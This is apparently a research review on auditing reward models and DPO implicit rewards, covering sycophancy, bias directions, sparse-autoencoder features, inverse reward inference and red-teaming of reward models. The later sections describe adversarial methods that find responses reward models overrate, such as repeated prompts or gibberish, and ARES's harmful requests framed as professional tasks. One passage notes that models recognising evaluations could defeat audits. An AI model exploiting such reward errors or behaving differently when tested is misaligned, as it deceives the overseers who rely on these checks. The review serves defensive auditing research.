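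The other difficulty is that OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy at release. A team that had thought to test the reward model for it could also have tested the policy, where the problem was about to affect users. An open-ended method such as ARGO could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to test for. But ARGO appeared almost a year after the incident, and I can only guess whether it would have revealed the sycophancy at the time.

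### Reading the internal computation

A reward model is itself a large neural network, so researchers who try to explain it instead of the policy still face an opaque network. But its output is simpler than the policy's, which gives them a definite quantity to trace.

The simplest internal method looks for a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein and colleagues took the average activation for answers with a hedge, subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the result to a length of one. Call this direction $p$. They then removed the component along $p$ from each new activation $h$:

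$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p.$$

This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, and the same technique reduced biases about length. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The technique failed for sycophancy because the network represents agreement with users who are wrong and agreement with users who are right along much the same direction. The researchers could not reduce the first without also reducing the second or causing some other drawback. An auditor can therefore measure this bias precisely and still have no simple way to remove it.

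Sparse autoencoders are meant to give a fuller account by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, ideally with each feature standing for something a person can recognise. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 16,384 features on a reward model for safety. It selected the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how closely each related to safety, and kept 32.

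To test whether these features mattered, the researchers flipped the labels on the 5% of training pairs in which the features most strongly favoured the safe response, then trained a new 1-billion-parameter reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench was 71.8, compared with 92.3 for the original, while its chat score hardly changed. Flipping 5% of the labels at random had almost no effect on safety. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest on the same measure raised the safety score to 94.2. The features therefore identify data that influences safety, although the tests covered only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

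The feature labels are less reliable. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet its score was positive, meaning it was more active in the responses people preferred. Perhaps it responds to refusals that name the harm involved. Someone who read only the label would misunderstand what the reward model favours.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off halfway through its layers, passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the reward as

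$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ a learned weight. In the largest version, at most 192 of about 65,000 features are active for any response, so an auditor can list every contribution to a score. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, for instance, and one for calculations and programming a positive weight.

Researchers can also adjust the weights to control the rewards. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, rewards rose for safe responses to safety prompts and stayed nearly the same elsewhere. The design did not reduce accuracy at the largest size, where the model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every other model in their comparison. The smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

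SARM's sum is exact and shows which features moved a score, but interpreting it depends on the features' names, which GPT-4o again supplied. It is unclear what some of the features represent. For example, one of the texts that activated the feature for "ethical considerations" was an ordinary offer to answer further questions. The layers that compute the features are also still as opaque as before.

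### Named scores and the choice of test set

Another way to make a reward readable is to train separate scores with names chosen in advance. ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, computes 19 such scores, including helpfulness, safety and honesty, and a small network sets the weight of each score for a given prompt. If the names are accurate, an auditor can see why a response received a high reward.

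An informal audit tested whether each of the 19 scores, taken alone, ranked responses as people had. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, only readability passed, ordering 71% of the pairs correctly. Safety ordered 52% correctly and helpfulness 43%. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 scores passed, and safety ordered 85% of the pairs correctly. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings from NVIDIA, every score except readability passed.

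The count of 18 is generous, since at least four of those scores fell below the audit's 65% threshold. But that doesn't explain such a large contrast between the datasets, which is probably mainly due to overall preferences mixing several qualities. In some of the Anthropic pairs, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others the less harmful one. If the less harmful response is a refusal, an accurate helpfulness score should rank it lower, and the audit then counts a correct score as a mistake.

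HelpSteer2 allowed a cleaner test because its annotators rated several qualities of each response separately. The audit used pairs that differed clearly in one quality and little in the others.

| Score | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, one quality varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
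| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The 86% figure comes from only 35 pairs, but the verbosity and complexity scores clearly measure something close to what their names suggest. The helpfulness score is more doubtful. On the 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety, harmlessness and instruction-following scores each ordered 71% correctly, more than the helpfulness score did. An auditor who saw a high safety score therefore could not be sure that safety was the reason for it.

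The same reward model can thus pass an audit on one dataset and fail it on another. A developer who used only one of these datasets could have concluded that the named scores were worthless or that nearly all of them were sound, depending on which dataset it was.

### Accurate scores and bad policies

Even a well-chosen test set measures errors only on the responses it contains, while training moves the policy towards responses that may be rare in it. Suppose the reference policy writes ordinary responses 99.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for ordinary responses and 0 for the strange one. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the strange one 10.

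The average error over the reference policy's responses is 0.01, and only about one test pair in 500 would contain the strange response. But with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for this reward model produces the strange response 89% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.11, compared with almost 1 for the reference policy. Doubling $\beta$ to 2 reduces the share of strange responses to 8%, but a larger error in the score would raise it again.

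An average error of at most 0.001 would be harmless here, because the reward model could overrate the strange response by only 1 point, and the policy would not write it more often than before. But that bound is safe only for this reference policy. If the strange response were a tenth as likely under the reference policy, the same average error would allow a score of 10, and the trained policy would write it 45% of the time.

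In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough error on the data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which the optimised policy can be bad. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy does not remove the problem in general. These are worst-case results, and they do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

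This undermines audits that only measure accuracy on held-out pairs. It is less of a problem for the exhaustive token search, which covers rare answers as thoroughly as common ones, but only when answers are one token long. For longer responses, an auditor has to deliberately search for high-scoring mistakes.

### Auditing the data or the policy instead

Both the direct pipeline and the one with an explicit reward model start with preference data, which an auditor can examine before either model is trained. The auditor can count how often the longer or more flattering response is preferred, or check which groups of people appear mainly in rejected responses. If Christian, Kirk and colleagues are right about the source of the low scores for minority groups, such a count would have given a warning without a reward model.

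What a reward model learns depends on its pretrained base model as well as its preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preferences with the same settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about love and relationships lower. Nobody could have found this difference by reading the labels, because they were the same for both. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce it substantially, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two families.

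Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced the difference to the language models, where it already appeared in the probabilities of the same words before any preference training. A policy trained directly from Llama or Gemma would also start with that model's leaning, so the developer may not need a reward model to find it.

Testing the finished policy measures what users will get, including the effects of the starting model, the KL penalty and the mixture of rewards, which an audit of one reward model does not capture. The studies of reward models mostly did not include this kind of test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear how the faults they found interact with the starting model and the KL penalty, and Fein and colleagues did not examine how far a policy picks up the biases they measured. Their nearest test used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 responses,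 which improved results on general instructions for four of the five models.

Testing the policy also has limits. Testers can do it only after training, and it covers only the prompts they try and the answers the policy happens to give. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues looked at fine-tuned models' word probabilities instead of reward scores, common openings such as "The" and "A" crowded out the answers they were interested in. A good policy also does not prove that its reward model is sound. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train a new policy from scratch.

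When a developer has limited time, testing the policy is more important than auditing the reward model, because a fault that reaches users matters whatever its source. The audit is most useful for finding that source. A sycophancy test on GPT-4o could have shown that the update was too agreeable, but the developers would still have had to work out which of several changes was responsible. Scoring the same flattering and honest answers under each reward signal is a quick way to start.

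## Whether the implicit reward can be audited instead

A developer who trains with DPO can still score any response, because the log ratio of the trained policy to its reference policy defines an implicit reward. An auditor could add a hedge before a correct answer, or a user's mistaken claim to the prompt, and see how that reward changes. Defenders of direct training can therefore argue that skipping the reward model doesn't reduce oversight. But the existence of this reward doesn't show how well it scores responses that were not in the training data. How much that matters depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

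### What the auditor has to compute

To compute the implicit reward, the auditor runs the same prompt and response through the trained policy and the reference policy. The auditor subtracts the reference policy's log probability from the trained policy's for each token, adds up the differences, and multiplies the total by $\beta$. Suppose the trained policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. The whole response then has a probability of 0.09 under the trained policy and 0.036 under the reference policy. The log ratio is log 2.5, or about 0.92, so with $\beta=0.1$ the implicit reward is about 0.092.

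Auditing the implicit reward requires the weights of both the trained model and the reference model, or token probabilities from someone who has them. A customer who sees only a chatbot's answers cannot do it. Scoring unfinished responses is also risky. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a mismatch when training fits only the total reward for a whole response, but someone uses the running total to score part of one.

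An auditor can rank responses to the same prompt by their log ratios without knowing $\beta$, but needs $\beta$ to calculate how strong the implied preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes $\beta$ as mapping log ratios to units of reward. If two responses differ by 3 in log ratio, the implied chance that people prefer the higher-ranked one is 57% with $\beta=0.1$ and 95% with $\beta=1$.

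A mistake about the reference policy does more damage. In the earlier example, the trained policy gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the correct reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put C first. Wrongly assuming reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would give log ratios of 0.58, 0.38 and −0.28, which reverse the order. *RewardBench* (2024) reports the same problem in real models. Replacing the correct reference with a similar base model reduced the implicit reward's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, and some developers release DPO models without clearly stating which reference they used. When the reference is missing, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1 for every response. The score is then the policy's log probability, which is high for any text that was already common before training.

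### A matched test of explicit and implicit rewards

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same loss. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit models applied a linear layer to the network's hidden representation of the whole response, and the implicit ones used the log ratio. The experiments covered six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with three random seeds each.

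They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and another on RewardMATH, which covers maths. To test whether the rewards depended on wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For the maths models, they instead used a different set of maths problems from RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

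| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards did worse than the explicit ones on reworded chat and fell almost to chance on the second set of maths problems. But after training on chat, they did ten points better than the explicit ones on maths and code, so they don't always generalise worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

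A smaller experiment shows the weakness more clearly. The researchers wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, and trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the implicit rewards consistently favored disagreement in the paraphrases.

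An implicit reward might pass or fail a test for sycophancy because of the auditor's choice of words. This is a serious weakness for an audit, since auditors mostly write their own test responses.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the difference to what a single training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. If the hidden representations stay fixed, a step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ changes the explicit score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by an amount proportional to

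$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response. The new response gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Since these representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the winner usually gains too, even if it shares no words with it.

The corresponding formula for the implicit reward multiplies each such similarity by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ. It is likely to be negative for tokens that could fill the same position, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. For example, making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Sure" less likely.

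The researchers also prove an extreme case in which representations are fixed and each response is one token. The loss then depends only on the output weights of tokens in the training pairs, so training never changes the relative probability of two tokens absent from those pairs. Their implicit rewards stay tied, and accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations separate good from bad. In their experiments, the researchers trained whole networks on longer responses, and the results suggest that the argument extends beyond the extreme case.

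### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues blamed the generation-verification gap, arguing that DPO has to learn both to recognise good responses and to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could still need tens of millions of attempts to find one.

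One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward ranked 98.0% correctly. However, the implicit model's policy produced no correct routes.

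So, at least on this task, a policy can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them. This result counts against using Swamy and colleagues' account of staged training to explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't refute the account as an explanation of why staged training produces better policies.

The implicit reward also differs from the explicit one because it uses the representations of partial responses and subtracts a reference term. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained explicit rewards on the partial responses as well, and implicit rewards without a reference term, and found that neither difference explained the gap.

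### Results that agree and results that do not

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit rewards on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on five others. On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit reward won 52% of the comparisons, close to a tie. On the other datasets it won over 90%, although the differences were modest. The implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

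The near tie on familiar data conflicts with the ten-point gap that Razin, Lin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. Tuning may partly explain this, since Lin and colleagues chose their settings by a search on that dataset and trained DPO for two passes through the data and the explicit reward for one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward at three model sizes and with four random seeds, in a summarisation test that also fixed the order of the training pairs.

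The explicit reward's better ranking on unfamiliar data also led to a better policy when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label fresh responses for iterative DPO. After two rounds, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest result in the other direction. It took reward models and DPO policies that Ivison and colleagues had trained on the same preference datasets and tested them on pairs in which GPT-4o had written both the correct and the faulty answer in several styles.

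| Preference data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward performed best on all four datasets, provided the auditor had the reference policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards trained on chat did well on maths and code, which are two of the benchmark's four subjects, so the studies may conflict less than they seem to. The importance of the reference policy is harder to reconcile with Swamy and colleagues' earlier finding that the implicit reward fit held-out labels better without it.

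The implicit reward of a released DPO model may be less accurate than any of these matched tests suggest. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while the best explicit reward model shown ranked 70.0% correctly. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

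### What the data taught and where the policy moved

Whether a poor ranking is a defect depends on what the auditor wants to know. A scorer whose ranking reverses when a response is reworded is a bad instrument for learning what the preference data favoured, for example whether annotators rewarded flattery. But if the auditor wants to know what training did to the policy, the log ratio measures that by definition, since it is the change in the response's log probability. In the experiment on agreement, the implicit reward was a poor guide to what the labels meant, but it correctly showed that training had shifted the policy towards disagreement phrased in other words.

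DPO can make a model less safe by shifting probability towards responses outside the labelled pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. In a simpler test, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and some of it went to "yes" and "Yeah".

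Here is how this could look for one unsafe request, with invented numbers:

| Response | Before training | After training | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| Compliance (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.18 |

The implicit reward ranks the labelled pair correctly, so an accuracy test on such pairs would miss the failure. An auditor who also scored the compliant response would see it immediately. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels might well rank compliance last. It would then reflect what the annotators wanted better than the implicit reward does, but it would describe this policy less accurately.

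The log ratio can also be computed for a policy trained with PPO, by anyone who has the weights of both the policy and the reference model. It may reveal changes that the reward model's scores would not have predicted. The ratio measures how the policy differs from the reference, so using the model from just before preference training isolates that stage, while using the pretrained model covers all training since.

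The log ratio measures how much training changed a response's probability, so it is a poor measure of how often the response occurs. A response whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a high log ratio of 6.9, but users will still almost never see it. A fault that was common before training and is just as common afterward has a log ratio of zero.

Researchers have begun to use these differences to search for faults that nobody listed in advance. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and counts which tokens the fine-tuning boosted most often. On models with deliberately injected biases, one pass turned up tokens related to only about a third of the biases, which is still a useful start for an auditor. Other ways of comparing two models can point to the wrong change. In *Simple LLM Baselines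 are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), one model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but both methods tested reported only that its answers had become shorter and less detailed.

The same differences can help measure rare behaviour. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start from a model that safety training has made fail very rarely. They reverse the change that training made to its token probabilities, and continue in that direction past the original model until failures are common enough to count. They then use the token probabilities of those failures to estimate the rate in the real models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled samples, while direct counting can take hundreds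 of thousands. However, the auditor has to specify the failure first.

### A reward model trained only for auditing

A developer who prefers DPO could still train an explicit reward model on the same preferences and use it only to study them. The matched experiments support this for chat, where the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one on both familiar and reworded responses. The explicit model would also give ARGO a steadier reward to describe in words. This adds one training run, but not the reinforcement learning that makes the staged pipeline expensive. Starting the reward model from the same base model as the policy would help, since reward models inherit some of their values from pretraining.

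Such a model does not shape the policy, unlike the reward model in a staged pipeline, so it is evidence about the policy only to the extent that both learned the same thing from the data. If it favours flattery, the preference data probably do too, and the developer has reason to test the policy for flattery. But if it scores refusals highly, the policy may still have moved towards compliance, as Llama 3 did.

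An auditor could therefore score the same responses with both the implicit and explicit rewards and look for disagreements. A response that the explicit reward model rates badly but that DPO made much more likely is worth checking. These studies did not try this, and the maths and code results give reason to expect false alarms, because the explicit reward was often the wrong one on those tasks.

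### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An auditor with no access to the preference data or the token probabilities can try to infer the reward from the policy's outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters that they had trained with PPO to be less toxic. They fitted a linear reward on the base model's representations to score non-toxic outputs from the trained policy above toxic outputs from the base model. The inferred rewards classified toxic and non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

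When the researchers trained new policies on the inferred rewards, the results were close to those from the original reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the inferred reward and to 6.7% with the original. But the researchers had fitted the inferred rewards to examples from a pool already sorted into toxic and non-toxic sentences. The experiment shows that someone who suspects an objective can recover a usable version of it, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

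In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. They pair an output of the trained policy with one from the original model for the same prompt, treat the first as the winner under the Bradley-Terry model, and calculate which reward weights remain plausible.

A short calculation shows what this kind of method estimates. Given two outputs $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the probability that $a$ came from the trained policy is

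$$\frac{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)+\pi(b)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=\sigma\big(\rho(a)-\rho(b)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the log ratio. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough reward, the best fit is therefore the log ratio itself, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The method estimates from samples what an auditor with both sets of weights could compute exactly. Its linear reward may be easier to interpret, but the samples cannot reveal more about the objective than the two policies do.

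Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta=1$ produce the same policy as rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with $\beta=2$, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the reward was strong or the penalty $\beta$ was weak. Limited data and imperfect fits widen the range of candidate rewards further. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and found eight that classified about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which objective training actually used.

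Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and narrowed the range of candidate rewards after each. A policy trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Policies trained on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true reward, without the broken text. For helpfulness, a less clear-cut objective, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly. The narrower range is only partly reassuring, because the calculation assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. If the true reward has another form, more data can make the auditor confident in a wrong answer.

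*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers the reward as readable code, which makes it easier to check. It does this from expert demonstrations in simulated control and phone tasks, not from chat models. Readable code also does not show which of several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well is the true one. Behaviour does not fully determine an agent's model of the world either, which makes its actions in new conditions harder to predict (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025).

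All of these methods assume that the policy behaves in the audit as it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can recognise an evaluation and react to it, a finite number of tests may not identify its objective. Computing log ratios instead of sampling outputs does not avoid this problem, because the probabilities also depend on the prompt and may differ when it looks like a test.

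### When each check becomes possible

At the first step of DPO, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. The reward changes only as the policy changes. A developer can pause the run and audit intermediate versions, but each one is already a policy with whatever faults the reward has. In the staged pipeline, the explicit reward model is complete before any policy is trained on it, so the developer can repair or discard it first.

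Checking a reward model early is only as useful as the check is at predicting how the trained policy will perform. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the PPO policies trained on them. The reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results on maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench. With only four models, neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

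Direct training also allows some early checks, such as using an audit-only reward model to expose problems in the preferences before DPO starts. For the failure that made Llama 3 comply with unsafe requests, Razin, Malladi and colleagues found a check that needs no reward model. It uses the starting model's hidden representations to measure how similar the two responses in each pair are, because training on pairs that are too alike tends to shift probability to other responses. Removing the most similar pairs before training prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss.

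## Testing a reward for exploitable errors before training on it

A staged pipeline finishes its reward model first, so a developer can attack that model before any policy learns from it. Red-teaming a reward model means searching for bad responses that score high and good responses that score low. Unlike a descriptive audit, which shows what the model generally favours, red-teaming looks for its worst failures.

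### What the search can find

Tests of a policy show only what the policy writes now. If the reward model greatly overrates a harmful response that the policy almost never writes, testers are unlikely to see that response before training makes it common. Searching for responses that the reward model scores highly could find it before then.

A reward model can also score good responses too low, which makes them rarer after training. If a helpful answer and a needless refusal are equally likely before training, and the reward model scores the answer 3 points below the refusal, the answer's share falls from 50% to 5%. These errors are harder to search for automatically because most low-scoring text really is bad, so the search has to use responses already known to be good.

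It also matters whether the policy shares the reward model's error. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts attack results as follows.

| | Reward model scores the harmful response low | Reward model scores the harmful response high |
|---|---|---|
| Policy does not write harmful responses | No failure | Error of the reward alone |
| Policy writes harmful responses | Error of the policy alone | Shared error |

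If the policy writes a harmful response that the reward model correctly scores low, more training against the same reward model should help. If the reward model overrates that response, training makes it more common, and nothing inside the pipeline counteracts this. If the reward model overrates a harmful response that the policy doesn't write, the error does no harm until the policy starts to write it, which may never happen.

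### Training an adversary against the reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for exploitable errors by training a second policy to fool the reward model. The adversary is rewarded when the target model scores a response above average and another reward model scores it very low. Such disagreement suggests that the response is unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Disagreement is therefore useful as a warning mainly when it is large.

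In a first test, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target rated the response above average and the large model rated it near the bottom. The adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained for too long against the target succeeded on 1.3%, because most of its responses were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

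The adversary also worked against three leading public reward models. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, people judged its responses worse than ordinary ones, even though the reward model scored them higher. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed against the others, so each reward model needs its own search. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the model with the gibberish problem, while people confirmed 83%.

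To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary response to the same prompt and labelled the attack as the loser, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences, retrained the model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. This shows only that the model resists this kind of search. The search misses any bad response that both reward models overrate.

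Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a standard one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the repair mostly delayed overoptimisation. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the improvement. The whole procedure took three times as much compute as standard training.

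None of this establishes a gain in safety. The judges rated the quality of the policies' answers, and the repaired model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. The comparisons covered other staged methods, including averages of several reward models, but not DPO.

### How ARES repairs the reward model and the policy

ARES targets safety and repairs both models. In its discovery stage, a language model without the usual refusals writes requests for harmful content, each set in a plausible professional or educational context. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one for each request.

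The policy being tested then answers the request, and a judge model rates its answer from 0 (completely safe) to 5. The reward model scores the prepared answers, which can expose the reward model's errors even if the policy refuses. When an attack succeeds, ARES becomes more likely to try similar combinations of topic and setting.

Liang and colleagues applied this to the small language model Qwen3-1.7B and a public reward model with 4 billion parameters. During discovery, they collected 4,000 samples in nine hours on eight GPUs, with a success rate of 63.5%.

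The repair has two steps, and their order matters:

1. The researchers fine-tune the reward model on the pairs that fooled it. They add general preference data to preserve its other abilities, and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.
2. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning against the repaired reward model, using the prompts on which it had failed, along with general and harmless ones.

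If the policy came first, it would learn from the same scores that had failed to penalise harmful answers.

On RewardBench, the repaired reward model's average safety accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. The model preferred harmful answers much less often on difficult requests that a model should not answer, where accuracy rose the most, from 78.7% to 94.8%. But it preferred needless refusals slightly more often on harmless requests that only sound dangerous, where accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

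The next table shows the policy's results. The middle column gives results after ordinary helpfulness training, which was the starting point for both kinds of safety training. "Standard safety data" means 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Measure | Helpfulness training only | Standard safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
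| Safe on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |

ARES made the policy considerably safer with little loss of capability, although the policy did worse on general knowledge than one trained on the standard data. Discovery succeeded 4.3% of the time when the researchers ran it again on the repaired system. Many of the remaining failures involved requests where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful.

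The safety rate counts only answers that the judge rated 0, which favours policies that refuse outright. Without the examples of harmless requests, the policy was safe on 99% of StrongReject but refused 19% of harmless requests. A developer who looked only at the first figure would have chosen the worse system. The judge seems reliable for this purpose. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

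### Whether the repaired reward made the policy safer

The comparison with standard safety data does not answer this, because Liang and colleagues also applied the two-step repair to that baseline. Both systems had a retrained reward model, so the difference in results comes from the data. The data helped only when the search for attacks adapted to which ones had succeeded. With uniformly chosen attacks, the final policy was safe on 91% of StrongReject prompts and 88% of HarmBench prompts, no better than with the standard data.

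A better test is the version that trained the policy on ARES prompts but kept the original reward model. That policy was safe on 94% of StrongReject and 86% of HarmBench, compared with 97% and 95% for the full method. It had 3,000 prompts instead of 4,000, which could explain part of the gap. But the full method reached 91% on HarmBench with just 2,000 samples, so the extra data probably doesn't explain all of it.

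This is reasonable evidence that a repaired reward can produce a safer policy than an unrepaired one, but it comes from one small policy and one reward model, and the gain on StrongReject is only three points. Training on the discovered prompts with the old reward model had already raised the StrongReject score from 79% to 94%, so most of the improvement over helpfulness training did not require the repair.

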